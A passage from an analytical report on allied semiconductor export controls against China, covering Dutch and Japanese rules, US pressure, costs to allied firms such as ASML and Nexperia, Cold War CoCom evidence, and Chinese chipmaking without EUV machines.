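| 1 April 2025 | Netherlands | Adds more deposition equipment, cleaning, inspection, upgrades for immersion machines, and lithography software |
| 28 May 2025 | Japan | Adds similar equipment and software, more etching machines, and advanced chips |
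| 15 November 2025 | Netherlands | Moves part of the national list to the new common EU list |

In September 2024, one day apart, the Dutch government tightened its lithography control and Japan loosened its own, bringing both to a threshold of 2.40 nanometres. BIS dates the Dutch change two days later than the Dutch gazette does. METI's *外為法の安全保障貿易管理に係る省令等改正* (2024) says Japan considered other countries' latest controls and revised its own to ensure a level playing field. Nikon, ASML's only rival in these machines, had faced the stricter national rule for more than a year. Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024) gives only security reasons for the Dutch change, saying that the less accurate machines could also help produce chips for advanced military uses.

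The 2025 lists match more closely. Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2025) and METI's *外為法の安全保障貿易管理に係る改正（重要・新興品目等）* (2025) both cover inspection machines that find defects of 21 nanometres or less, equipment that raises an immersion machine's output by at least 1%, and certain molybdenum and ruthenium deposition machines with a metal source designed to run above 75°C. The Dutch published their list on 15 January 2025, about six weeks after the American equipment rules of December 2024, and METI announced its plans two days later. The two ministries are unlikely to have chosen the same numbers independently, and METI says it acted in coordination with other countries.

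Japan's 2025 control on chips matches the American one less well. It covers only chips that have a processing score of at least 6,000 and can exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second with other chips. The United States had dropped its own condition on connection speed in 2023. Nvidia's H800 had avoided that condition by using slower connections, and it would apparently escape the Japanese control too. This gap matters less than it would in an American rule, because Japan is not a major source of AI processors.

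The November 2025 change made some Dutch controls, including those on the most accurate immersion machines, binding on every EU country. Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2025) shows that machines accurate to between 1.50 and 2.40 nanometres stayed on the Dutch national list, along with much of the equipment added that April.

#### The cost of giving notice

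The Dutch government announced its planned export controls on 8 March 2023, almost six months before they took effect. The trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, said that companies needed time to adapt (Government of the Netherlands, *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment*, 2023). Chinese buyers also used the time, importing $5 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022, according to a Financial Times analysis cited by CSIS. Most of it came from the Netherlands and Japan. The Dutch government gave one day's notice of further controls in September 2024.

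### What the allied rules leave open

The three systems differ most in what they do beyond listing products:

| | United States | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | Listed chips and machines, and any American item for an advanced Chinese chip factory | Listed machines, parts, software and technology | Listed machines, parts, software and technology; some advanced chips |
| Named target | China and other specified countries | None | None, but stricter licensing for China than for trusted partners |
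| Equivalent of the Entity List | Yes | None | A narrower list, for weapons of mass destruction and certain military uses |
| Servicing machines in China | Licence for American goods and for many American engineers at advanced factories | Licence for listed parts, software and technology | Licence for listed parts, software and technology |
| Nationals working abroad | Licence to support advanced chip factories, with an exemption for staff of allied firms | No equivalent for chip factories | No equivalent for chip factories |
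| Usual answer for the most advanced machines | Refusal, if the buyer is Chinese-owned | Case by case | Reportedly no presumption of refusal |

In 2022 SMIC, China's leading foundry, had some factories making 14-nanometre chips and others making 28-nanometre chips. An American company could not expect a licence to sell an ordinary etching machine to a 14-nanometre factory, even if the machine was not on the control list, because of what the factory made. A Japanese company could sell the factory a similar machine without a licence if Japan had not listed it. The agreement to stop backfilling therefore worked only for machines that the allies had listed.

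Kevin Wolf, a former head of export administration at the Commerce Department, testified to the Senate in February 2023, before either ally had published its rule. He predicted that neither would restrict its citizens' work for advanced Chinese factories, adopt an Entity List for chip firms, or control supplies to Chinese equipment makers. The last gap could be the most damaging in the long run, because a Japanese firm that sells unlisted components to a Chinese toolmaker may help China replace the finished machines that Japan withholds.

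The Netherlands has no "U.S. persons" rule, but it can still restrict ASML's support for listed machines already in China, because the Dutch rule requires a licence for special parts and for technology needed to use them. CSIS reports an allegation that the government declined to renew ASML's licence to service machines in China and supply spare parts.

A company may also move production abroad. In 2019 Japan began to require individual licences for sending certain chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. A World Bank analysis found that Japanese firms responded by making the chemicals at their South Korean subsidiaries. Japan had no equivalent of the Foreign Direct Product Rule to stop them. Production of chipmaking machines is much harder to move than production of chemicals, and the American rule covers some machines that allied companies make in third countries.

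CSIS considers country-wide controls better than rules aimed only at military buyers, because shell companies can buy for the Chinese military. The Dutch and Japanese lists partly avoid that weakness by requiring a licence for every sale of a listed machine to a Chinese buyer, though licensing officers still have to decide whether to believe the buyer.

### Where the allies found the legal power

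The Dutch government found that it could carry out the January agreement under existing law, although ASML had believed that parliament would have to pass new laws. Article 9 of the EU's dual-use regulation lets a member state control unlisted items for reasons of public security or human rights, and Dutch law gives that power to the trade minister. The minister could therefore act by order, without the agreement of other EU countries or a vote in parliament, where the coalition had a thin majority.

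CSIS had expected the Dutch to use Article 4, which covers items that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction, rather than Article 9. It suggested that Washington had stressed the link between chips and Chinese nuclear weapons partly to remind the Dutch that they could use Article 4. Article 9 was the better choice because it let the government also cite conventional weapons and the long-term security of the Netherlands and its allies.

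Japan imposed its controls under the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act of 1949, which it had strengthened after the Toshiba affair. Article 48 lets the government require licences for goods whose export could obstruct international peace and security, and Article 25 does the same for technology. METI only had to add specifications to an existing category of chipmaking equipment, so it did not change the act or the cabinet order issued under it.

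Germany has similar powers under its Foreign Trade and Payments Act. It can add items to a national list to protect essential security interests or public order, and in July 2024 it added items including equipment for wafer inspection and dry etching. German officials told CSIS they did this to align with the American controls. But they said restrictions on a particular country would have to go through a sanctions regime, and EU sanctions require unanimity. Earlier in 2024, American officials had reportedly asked Germany to stop Carl Zeiss from sending optical components for advanced chipmaking to China, and the German government was reluctant to act.

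South Korea can control exports under its Foreign Trade Act, and it has often used a separate law on industrial secrets to stop companies from transferring technology to China. It has been slower than Japan or the Netherlands to adopt chip controls because its economy depends on exports and it fears Chinese retaliation.

Taiwan belongs to none of the multilateral regimes but copies their lists into its own law. It also restricts its citizens and firms from supporting the Chinese chip industry. Soon after October 2022 it said it would support enforcement of the American Foreign Direct Product Rule. In June 2025 it added Huawei and SMIC to its own list of restricted organisations, so Taiwanese companies now need their government's permission to send them controlled goods. Earlier that year CSIS had found no ally that had publicly imposed such controls on Chinese AI or chip firms. The American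 rule already kept TSMC from making chips for Huawei, but Taiwanese officials can now act against a supplier under Taiwanese law.

CSIS concludes that a lack of legal power does not fully explain why allies have done less than Washington. The Netherlands has no ready equivalent of the Entity List, but it could have put more machines under export control in 2023, as it showed by doing so in 2024 and 2025.

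### What Washington could offer or threaten

One way Washington could put pressure on ASML was through the zero de minimis threshold, which applied American controls to some immersion machines if they contained any American parts. In September 2024 the Dutch government began controlling these machines itself, which ended the zero threshold for Dutch exporters and returned the licensing decision to The Hague. Reinette Klever, the new trade minister, said, "I've made this decision for reasons of security." The government may well have been sincere and also preferred to issue the licences itself.

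According to press reports in July 2024, American officials made a broader threat, telling allies that they might apply the Foreign Direct Product Rule if companies such as ASML and Tokyo Electron, Japan's largest equipment maker, kept giving China access to advanced technology. BIS expanded the rule in December but exempted Dutch and Japanese exporters from the main equipment controls. It did not exempt South Korea, which it judged to lack equivalent controls, and South Korea's exports of high-bandwidth memory also came under American rules.

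The threat probably doesn't explain everything that followed. Japan had published its September changes on 8 July, before the reports appeared, and its lithography revision narrowed the control. The Dutch extension came after the threat and could be a response to it. The larger Dutch and Japanese additions came in January 2025, when both countries already had their exemptions. Washington may have granted the exemptions because it expected new controls, or the allies may have added the controls to keep their exemptions.

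The United States also tried to reassure its allies that China would not replace their machines with its own. In December 2022 it added SMEE, a Chinese company trying to compete with ASML and Nikon, to the Entity List. This made it harder for SMEE to buy foreign light sources, mirrors and other components. CSIS thinks the listing probably helped persuade the Dutch and Japanese.

Unlike the other forms of leverage, intelligence could change what an ally wanted. If the classified reports of 2019 convinced Dutch leaders that EUV exports were dangerous, they stopped the exports on their own judgement. But American officials chose what to show them, and outsiders cannot check whether the evidence justified the conclusion.

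### Were the allies coerced?

The sequence of events supports the view that American pressure led the Netherlands and Japan to adopt similar controls. The Dutch had allowed the relevant exports to China until Washington objected, and both countries adopted their broader controls after an American request. They then repeatedly set technical limits similar to the American ones. Washington could also restrict some of their companies' sales without their consent, so refusing to cooperate might not have preserved the trade.

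Japan had been moving towards similar controls before October 2022. In June 2021, a government advisory committee recommended closer cooperation with like-minded countries on export controls. *半導体製造装置 23品目の貨物等省令追加に関する省令改正案の概要* (2023), from CISTEC, a Japanese export control centre founded after the Toshiba affair, describes adding 23 items of chipmaking equipment to the controls as a first step in carrying out that recommendation. Japan's National Security Strategy of 2022 also called for stronger export controls. In the Netherlands, the intelligence service described China in April 2023 as the greatest threat to the country's economic security, but the government had announced its controls a month earlier, so this is weaker evidence of what motivated them.

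The allies also refused some of what Washington wanted. In October 2024, more than a year after Japan's first controls, the leaders of the House committee on China wrote to the Japanese ambassador asking for "urgent action" on equipment sales. China was then buying about half of Japan's equipment exports of this kind. If American threats had determined the policy, Japan would probably have closed more of the gaps that Wolf described.

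Security concerns probably explain why both governments were willing to control the most advanced machines. American pressure better explains the timing and the choice of machines, especially for the Dutch. The evidence for this is circumstantial, because the governments kept the January agreement secret and officials who gave in to a threat would have good reason to say they acted for security.

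## What does following Washington cost an ally?

Allied toolmakers have lost less business than might be expected under the controls. ASML's machine sales to China nearly quadrupled between 2022 and 2025, mostly because Chinese factories bought models that the Dutch government still allowed. The allies have suffered in other ways. China has restricted exports of minerals that allied factories need, and in 2025 it stopped shipments from Nexperia, a Chinese-owned Dutch chipmaker, leaving European carmakers short of parts. South Korean and Taiwanese companies need American permission to keep buying equipment for their factories in China. Meanwhile, Washington has allowed sales to China of AI chips that it had earlier restricted.

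### Sales to China since 2022

ASML is the most exposed Dutch company, and its Chinese business grew quickly after the first American controls:

| Year | China's share of ASML's machine sales | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 14% | €2.2 billion |
| 2023 | 29% | €6.4 billion |
| 2024 | 41% | €8.9 billion |
| 2025 | 33% | €8.1 billion |

The last two shares come from ICT Business' *ASML Expects Orders to Surge in 2026*. Multiplying them by the system sales in ASML's *Financial performance* gives the values. China's share jumped from 8% in the first quarter of 2023 to 46% in the third, according to Caixin's *ASML Expects China Revenue Drop Following Backlog-Fueled Surge* (2026).

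In October 2025 ASML warned that its Chinese sales would fall significantly the following year. In January 2026 it explained that it had worked through a backlog of orders from the pandemic, and that China would provide about 20% of its total sales that year, according to StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. At the time that meant €7 billion to €8 billion. The AI boom then raised ASML's sales everywhere, including China. By October 2026 the company expected total sales of €44 billion to €45 billion, still with about 20% from China, according to the results interview in *ASML Holding NV* (2026). That would be roughly €8.9 billion including servicing, compared with about €10.2 billion on the same basis in 2024. China's share of ASML's sales has nearly halved in two years, but sales there have fallen by only about an eighth.

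These totals don't show what ASML would have sold without any controls. In January 2024 the company estimated that the new Dutch and American rules would affect 10% to 15% of its Chinese sales, or between €0.6 billion and €1 billion a year at the 2023 level. That estimate excludes EUV machines, which ASML has never been able to ship to China. The lost EUV business probably costs ASML little now, because it cannot make enough of these machines for its other customers. ASML (2026) told investors that by July 2026 it had received nearly all the EUV orders it needed for 2027. The loss would matter more in a slump, when a large extra customer could keep the factory busy.

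Other toolmakers had a similar boom. China's share of Tokyo Electron's sales rose from about a quarter in the year to March 2023 to about 44% the next year, and was still around 40% the year after that. At Applied Materials, the largest American toolmaker, the share rose from 28% in the 2022 financial year to 37% in 2024, then fell to 30% in 2025. At Lam Research, it fell from 31% to 26% in the year of the first controls, then rose to 42% before dropping to 34% in 2025.

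### Did allied firms gain from American restraint?

When allies complain about the controls, Americans often reply that allied companies have benefited from them. The Dutch and Japanese rules still allow some sales that American firms cannot make. Caixin reports that in October 2025 a House committee pointed to ASML's strong sales in China and argued that toolmakers had benefited despite the controls. The committee put Chinese purchases from the five largest toolmakers, three of them American, at $38 billion in 2024, about two-thirds more than in 2022.

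ASML's growth is poor evidence of backfilling, because no American company makes competing lithography machines. Tokyo Electron is a better test, since it competes with Lam and Applied Materials in etching and deposition. Its sales in China grew by roughly half in the year to March 2024, while its sales elsewhere fell sharply. But Applied Materials' sales in China also grew, by about 40% between 2022 and 2024. Some of Tokyo Electron's growth may have come from orders that American firms had to refuse, but most of it seems to have come from the same surge in Chinese buying that helped those firms.

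The American reply is therefore fair as far as past sales go. Allied toolmakers' sales to China have not collapsed under the controls, and some toolmakers may have won customers from American rivals. But they still worry about what comes next. *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026) reports that in October 2026 ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said a bill in Congress to restrict more DUV machines would speed up China's development of competing technology. ASML has an obvious interest in saying so, but Chinese toolmakers have already gained market share, which supports the point.

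### How China has retaliated

In July 2023, days after the Dutch government published its DUV rule, China announced that exporters would need licences for gallium and germanium, which are used in specialised chips, fibre optics and infrared equipment. China produced about 98% of the world's raw gallium and around 60% of its germanium. The licence requirement applied to every destination, so it affected Japanese and European buyers as well as American ones. In December 2024, the day after Washington announced its new equipment rules, China banned exports of both metals to the United States alone.

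Rare earths gave Beijing more leverage, because they go into magnets for cars, weapons and factory machinery. China began requiring licences for seven of them in April 2025. In October it announced much broader rules, which would have covered some foreign-made goods if Chinese rare earths accounted for as little as 0.1% of their value. The American de minimis rule works similarly. ASML needs rare earths too. Dassen said the company had enough materials for the next couple of months but could not predict the effect on the wider industry, The Edge Singapore reported.

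Some of the pressure has been less public. According to press reports in September 2024, Chinese officials repeatedly warned Japan of severe economic retaliation if it further restricted the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment. Toyota reportedly told the Japanese government that it feared losing access to critical minerals. Japan went ahead with new controls in 2025.

South Korea has faced demands from both Washington and Beijing. Before China barred the American company Micron from critical infrastructure projects in 2023, Washington reportedly asked Seoul to discourage Samsung and SK Hynix from taking over the lost sales. In 2025, China reportedly told Korean companies not to sell products containing Chinese rare earths to American defence firms. The Chinese commerce ministry also threatened countermeasures against any country that made a trade deal with Washington at China's expense,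 as Tan (2026) recounts in *The Nexperia Crisis Shows Why Export Controls Need Allied Coordination*.

### Nexperia

Nexperia makes simple, cheap chips for airbags, lighting and power systems. Carmakers cannot quickly replace them, because any substitute must first meet strict reliability standards. The company is based in the Netherlands and makes many of its wafers in Europe, but it sends more than 70% of its chips through China for assembly, testing or packaging. The Chinese group Wingtech owns the company.

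The United States put Wingtech on the Entity List in December 2024, accusing it of helping the Chinese government acquire sensitive chip technology. The restrictions did not initially apply to Nexperia, which was a separate company. At the end of September 2025, the Affiliates Rule extended them to Nexperia because Wingtech owned more than half of it.

On 30 September the Dutch economy minister invoked a Cold War emergency law that let him block decisions by Nexperia's management. A week later the Enterprise Chamber, a business court in Amsterdam, suspended Nexperia's Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, and gave an independent administrator control of Wingtech's voting rights.

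The Dutch government denied acting under American pressure, but court documents suggest that the pressure mattered. They record Dutch officials telling Nexperia that it might get an exemption from the American restrictions if it removed Zhang. Tan compares the American approach to a ransom note. American pressure does not explain the whole intervention, however, because the Dutch also had concerns of their own. The minister feared that Nexperia would move technology and production out of Europe, and the court had reason to suspect a conflict of interest, since Nexperia was ordering wafers from another company that Zhang controlled.

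China responded in early October by forbidding Nexperia's Chinese operation and its subcontractors to export the finished chips. The Chinese staff were also told to ignore orders from the Netherlands. Nexperia's headquarters later stopped sending wafers to its Chinese factory, so each half of the company was withholding what the other needed. By late October Volkswagen and Volvo were warning they might have to close plants.

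Donald Trump and Xi Jinping settled the most urgent part of the dispute themselves. Under the truce they reached on 30 October, the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year and China paused its newest rare-earth controls. China said on 1 November that it would allow some exports of Nexperia chips to resume. The Dutch minister suspended his order on 19 November, but European carmakers did not find a way around the shortage until January 2026.

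Both governments have since prolonged parts of the truce. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension of the American rule until 10 January 2027. China extended its suspension of export controls on 16 American organisations by two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

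The fight over Nexperia continues in court. In November 2026 Nexperia sued Wingtech, Zhang and two of its own Chinese entities for $2 billion, alleging that they had built a rival supply chain in China. Wingtech rejected the claims, according to Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* (2026). EconoTimes' *Nexperia Says It Seeks Damages From Wingtech, Founder in Dutch Court* (2026) reported that Wingtech already had its own claim in Guangdong, which it valued at about €1 billion.

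On 11 November the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to withdraw some of its Chinese claims or face penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech said it would appeal and that the order had no force in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026). The court also told Wingtech to stay out of Nexperia's daily business, according to Nieuws.nl's *Wingtech vecht uitspraak over Nexperia aan* (2026). Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that the officials the court put in charge are now asking investors whether they would buy a stake. The officials deny planning to split the company, but Wingtech says they proposed separating the Chinese operations.

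The Netherlands had not copied the Affiliates Rule, and Dutch officials had advance notice of it but no say in it. An ally can thus suffer Chinese retaliation over an American rule that it neither adopted nor agreed to, and then depend on Washington and Beijing to end the dispute.

### Factories that need American permission

Samsung makes flash memory in Xi'an, SK Hynix makes memory in Wuxi and Dalian, and TSMC makes processors in Nanjing. The October 2022 rules threatened to cut these factories off from American machines and parts, even though their owners were based in friendly countries. BIS gave the three companies one-year waivers.

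BIS later replaced the waivers with an older scheme for "validated end users". Under this scheme, it approves a factory in advance, and American suppliers can send that factory agreed items without separate licences. Samsung and SK Hynix received this status with no expiry date in October 2023, and TSMC received it in 2024. This let the companies plan several years ahead, which matters because their factories cost billions of dollars and regularly need new machines.

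In late summer 2025 BIS withdrew the approvals, effective 31 December. It said it would license what the factories needed to keep running, but not expansion or upgrades. It expected to receive about 1,000 more licence applications a year as a result. BIS presented the old arrangement as a loophole that gave foreign companies an advantage over American chipmakers, which had no such privilege.

Just before the deadline, the United States reportedly agreed to annual licences for Samsung and SK Hynix, covering their equipment needs for 2026. TSMC also received an annual licence for Nanjing. The companies avoided an immediate shutdown, but they must now reapply each year. A memory factory that cannot upgrade gradually becomes uncompetitive, even if it gets every spare part it requests. South Korea's government cannot solve the problem by issuing its own licences for American machines.

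The withdrawal also weakens Washington's bargaining position in future talks. The exemption had no expiry date but lasted less than two years, so Seoul has good reason to doubt the value of the next one it is offered in return for new controls.

### Trading the controls

Nvidia designed the H20 chip to stay below the 2023 limits, but in April 2025 the Trump administration told the company it needed a licence to sell the chip to China. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion. Allied suppliers lost business too, since TSMC made the processor and Samsung supplied its memory. Samsung later named the American restrictions as one reason for a sharp fall in its profits.

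In July the administration said it would grant licences for the H20 after all. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked the decision to a deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets. In August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from the chip in China. By then Beijing was discouraging Chinese companies from buying the H20. The chip was as useful for military research in July as it had been three months earlier, so allies could reasonably conclude that the control was open to bargaining.

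Trump went further in December 2025, when he announced that Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. BIS changed its licensing policy accordingly in January 2026.

Tan argues that Washington's decision to permit H200 sales to China is unfair to the allies. TSMC needs ASML's EUV machines to make the chip, and the Netherlands bore a high cost by giving up sales of those machines to China. The cost to ASML looks smaller than Tan suggests, given the queue for its machines. Unlike an EUV machine, an H200 also does not enable a Chinese company to make more chips. The administration's supporters argue that selling chips keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology.

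That defence would be more persuasive if Washington had applied it consistently. Since 2022 it had told allies that the chips themselves were dangerous. A Dutch minister who must justify lost sales to parliament, or a Korean minister facing Chinese threats over minerals, needs that argument to still hold after the next trade negotiation.

In late 2026 BIS still considers H200 sales to China case by case, but its November rule restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres. The rule also makes it harder for chip factories and packaging firms to show that a customer's chip falls outside the controls, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Companies in Taiwan and elsewhere in Asia will have to do much of the extra checking, while Nvidia can apply to sell the H200 directly to China.

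## Did the controls keep the technology out, then and now?

Export controls delayed the Soviet Union and China and raised their costs, but they rarely kept a technology out completely. The Soviet Union obtained thousands of Western chipmaking machines, many through smugglers, but its computer industry remained years behind, partly because its factories used the machines badly. China has bought most of its foreign machines legally and uses them much better. But it has never received an EUV lithography machine, and in September 2026 Huawei admitted that it could not make enough AI chips to meet demand.

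### What counts as success

A control succeeds completely if the rival never gets the technology, and partly if the rival has to wait for it or pay more for a worse version. It is fairly easy to check whether the rival got the technology, but delay and extra cost are much harder to measure because nobody can observe what the rival would have had under free trade. If Soviet chips were five years behind American ones and would have been four years behind without controls, the controls delayed the Soviets by only one year.

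Whether the controls worked also depends on their goal. Lind and Mastanduno point out that CoCom clearly failed if its purpose was to stop the Soviet Union from being a military rival, since the Soviets threatened NATO for four decades. They find it harder to judge whether CoCom helped the West keep its lead in military technology, and most of the Cold War estimates concern that lead.

### How far behind was the Soviet Union?

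In 1978 Maurice Mountain, who had directed the Defense Department's work on export controls, estimated that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of about two to five years. That was the whole lead, so the controls' share must have been smaller. In 1981 Philip Hanson, who wrote a detailed study of Soviet trade in technology, concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military power.

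The Congressional Research Service's *Technology Transfer and National Security Issues* (1982) reprints a gloomier CIA report from April of that year. The CIA found that over more than ten years the Soviet bloc had acquired hundreds of pieces of chipmaking equipment, worth hundreds of millions of dollars, for every stage from preparing wafers to testing finished chips. It estimated that the acquired equipment and know-how, if combined, could meet all of the Soviet military's need for high-quality microelectronics, or half of the country's total need for microelectronics. Soviet factories may have been producing much less than this potential output.

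Better evidence came from a KGB officer code-named Farewell, who in 1981 gave the West internal records of the Soviet effort to acquire technology. The Pentagon used them in a white paper, *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985), which describes two programmes. In one, the commission that coordinated Soviet weapons development collected single machines, samples and documents for engineers to copy. It set aside about half a billion roubles a year for this, roughly $1.4 billion at the time. In the other, the foreign trade ministry and the intelligence services bought production equipment in bulk, often through front companies and Western middlemen. The Pentagon knew of more than 300 firms in over 30 countries that had diverted goods. Richard Mueller, a West German dealer, had more than 75 companies at one point.

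By the early 1980s the Soviets had acquired more than 2,500 major pieces of Western chipmaking equipment, some of which was not under export controls. The Pentagon considered this equipment the main reason the West's lead in microelectronics shrank from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in 1985.

The starting figure is hard to reconcile with Mountain's. Both estimates came from defence officials and describe roughly the same period, but the low end of one is twice the high end of the other. They may have measured different things, since a country can put a few good chips into a missile long before it can mass-produce them. The National Academies' *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem* warned in 1987 that the officials who wrote the Farewell records may have exaggerated their successes to impress their superiors.

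A secret study from March 1985, the CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985), used a more transparent method. Its analysts found out when American and Soviet manufacturers first delivered civilian products that did the same job, and counted the years between:

| Product | American lead |
|---|---|
| Microprocessors | 4–6 years |
| Semiconductor working memory | 3–5 years |
| Magnetic core memory | about 5 years |
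| Magnetic disks | about 10 years |
| Supercomputers | at least 9 years |

Judging the Soviets by their first deliveries makes them look stronger than they were, because few deliveries might follow. Companies outside the communist countries shipped over 60 million microprocessors in 1983. The CIA suspected, from fragmentary information, that Soviet output was 100 to 1,000 times smaller.

The CIA and the Pentagon both put the Soviets 4–6 years behind in microprocessors, but the CIA expected them to fall further behind during the rest of the decade. The Pentagon's account of a shrinking gap doesn't rule that out, since its own analysts expected copying to become harder as chips grew more complex. In 1987 the National Academies panel put the Soviets 5 to 10 years behind in most dual-use technology and saw no sign that they were catching up.

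### Why the machines did not close the gap

In December 1976 a Japanese company handed over a complete factory in Yerevan, in Soviet Armenia, for making a type of computer memory from magnetically coated wires. The factory could make 120 million bits of memory a year, but in its first 18 months it made fewer than 8 million, less than a twentieth of its capacity for that period. The CIA blamed low-quality Soviet metals, not the Japanese equipment. The Japanese company stopped making this kind of memory in the year of the handover, so the factory's product would have been outdated even if production had gone well.

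Hanson and the historian Chris Miller, whose arguments Lind and Mastanduno adopt, think the Soviet economy was generally bad at using foreign technology. Factory managers had to meet production quotas, and a new process could disrupt output for little reward. In the chemical industry, imported equipment led to further imports instead of Soviet improvements. One group of managers made British exporters rewrite the instruction "open valve A" to specify both hands and three anticlockwise turns. Miller argues that copying chips kept the Soviets behind, because the West had moved on by the time they could make the copies.

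Soviet engineers copied one Intel processor so closely that they kept most of its part number. But a chip's visible design reveals only some of the knowledge needed to manufacture it. The National Academies panel noted that American firms needed considerable time to reproduce a product even at their own foreign subsidiaries, which had full access to the equipment and instructions. *Selling the Russians the Rope?* (Gustafson, 1981), a study for the RAND research institute, therefore treated absorption as the most important question about technology transfer. To absorb a technology, an importer had to spread it beyond one or two showcase factories and then improve on it.

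The Soviets did absorb some of the Western technology they obtained, especially for weapons. A secret American intelligence estimate, released in the CIA's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II*, called Western technology a major factor in Soviet advances in microelectronics and computers since the early 1970s. Soviet officials thought documents on the American F-18 fighter had saved them five years in developing radar. The armed forces got first choice of the best scientists and equipment, so they suffered less from the economy's general problems.

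A few machines could also matter a lot if they made parts for many other products. In the 1970s the Soviet Union legally bought American machines for grinding the tiny, precise ball bearings used in missile guidance systems. The CIA thought the Soviets could probably have made good enough bearings with their own machines, but only slowly and by discarding an abnormally high share. Refusing the sale would therefore have made the bearings later and more expensive, but would not have stopped the Soviets from producing them.

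CoCom's effect is hard to isolate because Soviet factories absorbed foreign technology poorly. If they wasted much of the equipment they obtained, a large technology gap would probably have remained even under free trade. But the embargo may also have made the technology harder to absorb. Buyers of smuggled machines could not openly ask the manufacturer for training and repairs, although some smugglers installed and serviced the machines themselves. They also risked getting equipment that didn't work, because the United States used what it learned from Farewell to supply some sabotaged equipment and faulty designs.

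The trade in silicon comes closer to a before-and-after test. Until 1980 the Soviets legally bought hundreds of tons of the highly pure silicon used in chips. After Western governments restricted its sale, the Soviets still got it from smugglers. The restrictions presumably raised the price and made supplies less reliable, but they did not stop the Soviets from getting silicon.

Other figures from the Soviet records are ambiguous. Each year the collectors fully or partly met about a third of the weapons industries' requests for Western hardware and documents. The Pentagon took the unmet requests as a sign that Western security measures had some effect. According to the National Academies, about 70% of the items the Soviets acquired were subject to export controls. This share was much the same in 1981–85 as in 1976–80, when the controls were looser, but it does not show how many other purchases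 the tighter rules prevented.

Western intelligence officials told the National Academies panel that spying, which export licensing does little to prevent, had helped the Soviet military most, followed by smuggling of controlled goods and then by purchases of uncontrolled ones. The panel still considered CoCom a "reasonably effective, albeit imperfect" instrument by 1987. The evidence fits a modest version of that judgment, in which the embargo added somewhat to a technological lag that the Soviet economy would have had anyway.

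### How China makes advanced chips without EUV

Chinese chipmakers stockpiled Dutch and Japanese machines before the allied controls of 2023 took effect, and kept buying heavily afterwards. The five largest foreign toolmakers made 39% of their worldwide revenue in China in 2024, according to *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 report by the House Select Committee on the CCP. The committee credited the Bureau of Industry and Security with some success in impeding advanced Chinese production, but found significant gaps.

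SMIC could not buy EUV machines, so it used DUV machines to make 7-nanometre chips, including Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processor. Lind and Mastanduno report that it has also made 5-nanometre chips this way. At the time, TSMC was making 3-nanometre chips, so SMIC was not as far behind as American supporters of the EUV control might have hoped.

But DUV is an expensive way to make such chips. The factory has to print several patterns on the same layer, and each extra pass takes machine time and could ruin the chip. SMIC's share of usable chips per wafer is much smaller than TSMC's.

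If a wafer holds 60 large AI processors and 80% of them work, the factory gets 48 usable chips. At 40%, it gets 24 and must process twice as many wafers to fill the same order. The extra passes slow production further. A company can accept this for a flagship phone or a government project, but it is a serious problem when customers want hundreds of thousands of AI chips.

Chinese engineers could avoid much of this problem if they had their own EUV machine. Huawei has invested in a huge research centre in Shanghai that will develop lithography machines, and has recruited engineers from leading foreign companies. ASML reported that a former employee had stolen information about its technology and gone to China. Yet Dutch and Japanese suppliers still had nearly the whole lithography market in 2024, while Chinese toolmakers had made more progress in dry etching.

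### Huawei in 2026

Huawei is developing new AI chips faster than it had planned. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that the company has split its next processor, the Ascend 960, into two versions and brought the one for training AI models forward by nine months. Huawei's published plans now run to 2029. The company also admitted that its supply could not keep up with demand.

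According to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), Huawei's Ascend 960 chip will go on sale in 2027. Huawei's chips still trail Nvidia's best, and Huawei compensates partly by linking very large numbers of them together. That works only if it can get enough chips. A cluster of weaker processors needs more wafers for the same computing power, and DUV production already uses wafers inefficiently.

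Huawei also makes its own memory for these processors. Until December 2024, Chinese companies could buy large amounts of foreign high-bandwidth memory because the American rules had focused on processors. Controls on memory may therefore have started to limit Chinese AI chips much later than controls on lithography did.

ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reports that Eric Xu, one of Huawei's leaders, said the company's Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China. Huawei acknowledged that reliable figures for Nvidia's share were hard to collect. A larger share for Huawei also doesn't mean that Chinese customers have enough chips, because American controls and Beijing's discouragement had both held down Nvidia's sales.

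### Where the controls leaked

Chinese companies got round the controls in several ways, and closer agreement among allies would have stopped only some of them:

| Route | Example | Would matching allied rules have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Different rules among allies | Dutch or Japanese sales to Chinese firms that American companies could not supply | Yes |
| High thresholds | Nvidia's H800; foreign memory before December 2024; older DUV machines | Only if the shared limits were stricter |
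| Stockpiling | Machines imported before the allied rules of 2023 | Yes, if all the rules had started together |
| Smuggling | Nvidia chips resold through shell companies | Only if the allies also enforced them better |
| Renting | Chinese firms using AI chips in foreign data centres | Only if the rules covered use as well as sale |

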